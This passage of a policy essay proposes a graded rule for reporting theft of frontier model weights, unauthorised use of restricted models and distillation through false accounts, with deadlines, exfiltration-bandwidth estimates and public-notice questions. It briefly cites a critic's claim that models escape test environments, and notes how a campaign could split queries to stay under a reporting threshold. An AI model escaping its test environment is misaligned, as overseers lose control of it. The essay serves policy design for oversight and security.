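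That bill's definition of model weights is also the provision most likely to cover the false accounts, but it probably doesn't. It includes "other internal artifacts" that are sufficient to reproduce a model substantially. Three million answers might help a rival imitate some of the model's abilities, but they are outputs, and the developer sent them to its customers on purpose. The Code lets a developer combine several similar serious incidents in one report. To cover the false accounts, it would also have to let small events add up to a serious incident, and it doesn't.

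### A graded rule

A legislature could combine the best parts of these rules into a single rule that requires less certainty as the possible damage grows. It would apply only to models that could materially help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks. The table lists what would require an initial report to a single authority. The figures are proposals for testing, not established safety limits.

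| Event | What sets off the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Possible access to stored weights | The developer learns of an event through which an unauthorised person may have had access, including the theft of a working login | 72 hours |
| Use of a restricted model | The developer reasonably believes that someone outside the approved group has used it | 72 hours |
| Use of a publicly available model | The developer reasonably believes that linked false accounts or stolen keys have made 100,000 exchanges in 90 days | 30 days |

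The initial report would contain only what the developer knew. The AI Incident Reporting Act already calls for details such as a suspected attacker or route "to the extent known at the time", and directs the Secretary of Commerce to allow for incomplete facts.

A federal version might also spare developers a second report to California. SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer can then comply with California's reporting section by following the federal law, according to Counsel Stack's text.

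### Possible access and missing logs

Under this rule, the developer in the nine-day login case would have 72 hours to name the model, give the dates and say which logs were missing. It would then have to presume that the weights had been accessed, keep investigating and send updates, unless it produced reliable evidence that nobody had opened the store. If complete logs showed no access, it could withdraw the report. In the case of the copy found on an outside server, the authority would not need the presumption and could start investigating that server at once.

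The developer could also try to show that the thief had no way to take a useful copy. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes. This is how much could have left during the six days without logs:

- At 1 gigabit a second, 65 terabytes could have left, enough for 32 full copies.
- At 10 megabits a second, 648 gigabytes could have left. That is only a third of the file, but a compressed copy a quarter of the original size would have fitted.
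- At 1 megabit a second, 65 gigabytes could have left, which is too little for either.

A presumption that the thief had copied the model would be rebutted only if he had the slowest connection and no other way to get the weights out. For unreleased models, the Code already requires signatories to keep a register of every device that stores the weights and to use alerts for copying to devices they don't manage. These measures would help show whether he had another route.

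The rule also needs a narrow exception for the clerical error that worried the Business Software Alliance. If an employee opened the store by mistake and complete records showed that she neither copied nor changed anything, the developer could list the event in a periodic summary. The FRONTIER Act would already require large developers to send the government summaries of their internal risk assessments, every three months by default, and the list of errors could go with them.

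Critics will say that a potential-access trigger has no clear limit. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes a related complaint about the FRONTIER Act. Its writer, who isn't a lawyer, reads the clause on loss of control as covering every model that escapes a test environment, and argues that "the perimeter always leaks". If the perimeter around stored model weights always leaks too, developers might report constantly.

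Requiring a definite event and protecting only stored weights should keep the number of reports low. If, hypothetically, five developers each had 100 accounts that could read the weights, and thieves obtained 2% of these logins in a year, the developers would file ten reports. The total would be much higher if officials treated every serious software flaw as an event, so the law would need to exclude unexploited flaws.

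A harder objection to the presumption is that it can make an ordinary technical failure look like a theft. If a disk breaks and six days of logs disappear, the developer has to treat its best model as accessed by criminals who may never have signed in, and it may never be able to prove that they didn't. Customers could leave, insurers could raise their prices, and a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the report.

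A legislature can reduce this unfairness without removing the presumption. The presumption should decide only whether the developer must report and investigate, not whether it was negligent. The official record should read "access not ruled out", and the authority should be able to close an old case without calling it a theft. Neither OMB's contract terms nor the European Commission treats a report as an admission of fault. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, doubts whether the Commission's assurance will hold in practice, and a developer might reasonably share that doubt until a statute makes the assurance binding.

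The presumption is still worth keeping because it gives developers a reason to maintain good logs. According to act legal, the Commission notes that evidence from before an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten, and considers it essential that developers have ways to record it in advance.

### Unauthorised use

In the case of the contractor's account, the developer would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that outsiders had used the restricted model, even though there were only five of them and their purpose was harmless. The developer restricted the model because of what it could do, and a spy could use the same route that the five programmers found by accident or out of curiosity.

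For a publicly available model, the trigger needs a minimum number of exchanges, because thieves use stolen keys every day. Anthropic's accusations of February 2026 allow a rough check of where to set it. A threshold of one million exchanges would have caught the campaigns Anthropic attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot but missed DeepSeek's, at just over 150,000. A threshold of 100,000 in 90 days could catch all three, depending on how long each campaign lasted. About 100 accounts would reach it if each made 11 exchanges a day, roughly the average in Anthropic's disclosure if the campaigns lasted two months. If the rival in case D collected all its answers within 90 days, its false accounts would reach 30 times this threshold.

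A campaign could still stay under the limit by dividing its queries among developers. If a rival spread 400,000 exchanges evenly across five developers, each would see 80,000 and none would have to report. Gomez and colleagues found that criteria based on patterns need data from several developers at once. The periodic summaries could therefore include smaller campaigns, with enough technical detail for the authority to connect them.

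The most serious objection to this part of the rule is that the rival's use of false accounts may be a commercial dispute. The rival broke the developer's terms and perhaps gained an unfair advantage, but it received answers that the developer sells to anyone. A duty to report would involve the government in policing which companies may learn from each other's products, and a developer could use its reports to damage a competitor. The duty would also encourage developers to monitor customers closely, because they can link the accounts only by comparing customers' prompts and payment details.

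The best argument for this part of the rule is that a rival may acquire a dangerous ability without the safeguards around it. Limiting the rule to dangerous models makes this argument more plausible, but the public disclosures don't measure how much ability rivals gained, so the evidence is weaker than it is for the part on model weights. A cautious legislature could start with restricted models and require only periodic summaries of false accounts until the authority knows more.

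### Telling the public

Reports under the graded rule would stay confidential unless harm to people or property became likely. The authority, rather than the developer, would make that judgment, because it might know of threats the developer couldn't see. Before then, it could warn likely targets privately.

None of the four cases would lead to a public notice on the facts given. In the case of the stolen copy, the authority might ask hospitals and power companies to fix known flaws quickly, without saying why. If investigators then found messages offering the model to an extortion gang, harm would be likely and the authority should tell the public. Other criminals could learn from an earlier notice that a copy existed and where to look for it. A publicly listed developer might have to tell investors sooner if the theft was material to them, so the statute would have to set out how that duty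 fits with the rules on public notice.

This arrangement could also protect officials and companies from embarrassment. An authority that failed to find a stolen model would have a reason to keep deciding that harm wasn't yet likely. Outsiders could not challenge that judgement, and people who might have protected themselves would learn of the danger too late. The OCC's own breach gives some support to this worry, since several banks learned from the press how serious it was.

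Reporting to elected representatives would provide a partial check. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to tell congressional leaders and committee heads within 48 hours of receiving a report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would add a yearly report to Congress and the President, starting in 2028, with anonymous, combined figures. The industry has so few companies that readers may still guess which developer lost its weights. If officials removed enough detail to prevent that, the public would learn very little. A yearly count of cases in which access was "not ruled out" would at least show how often developers lacked the records to determine whether anyone had gained access.
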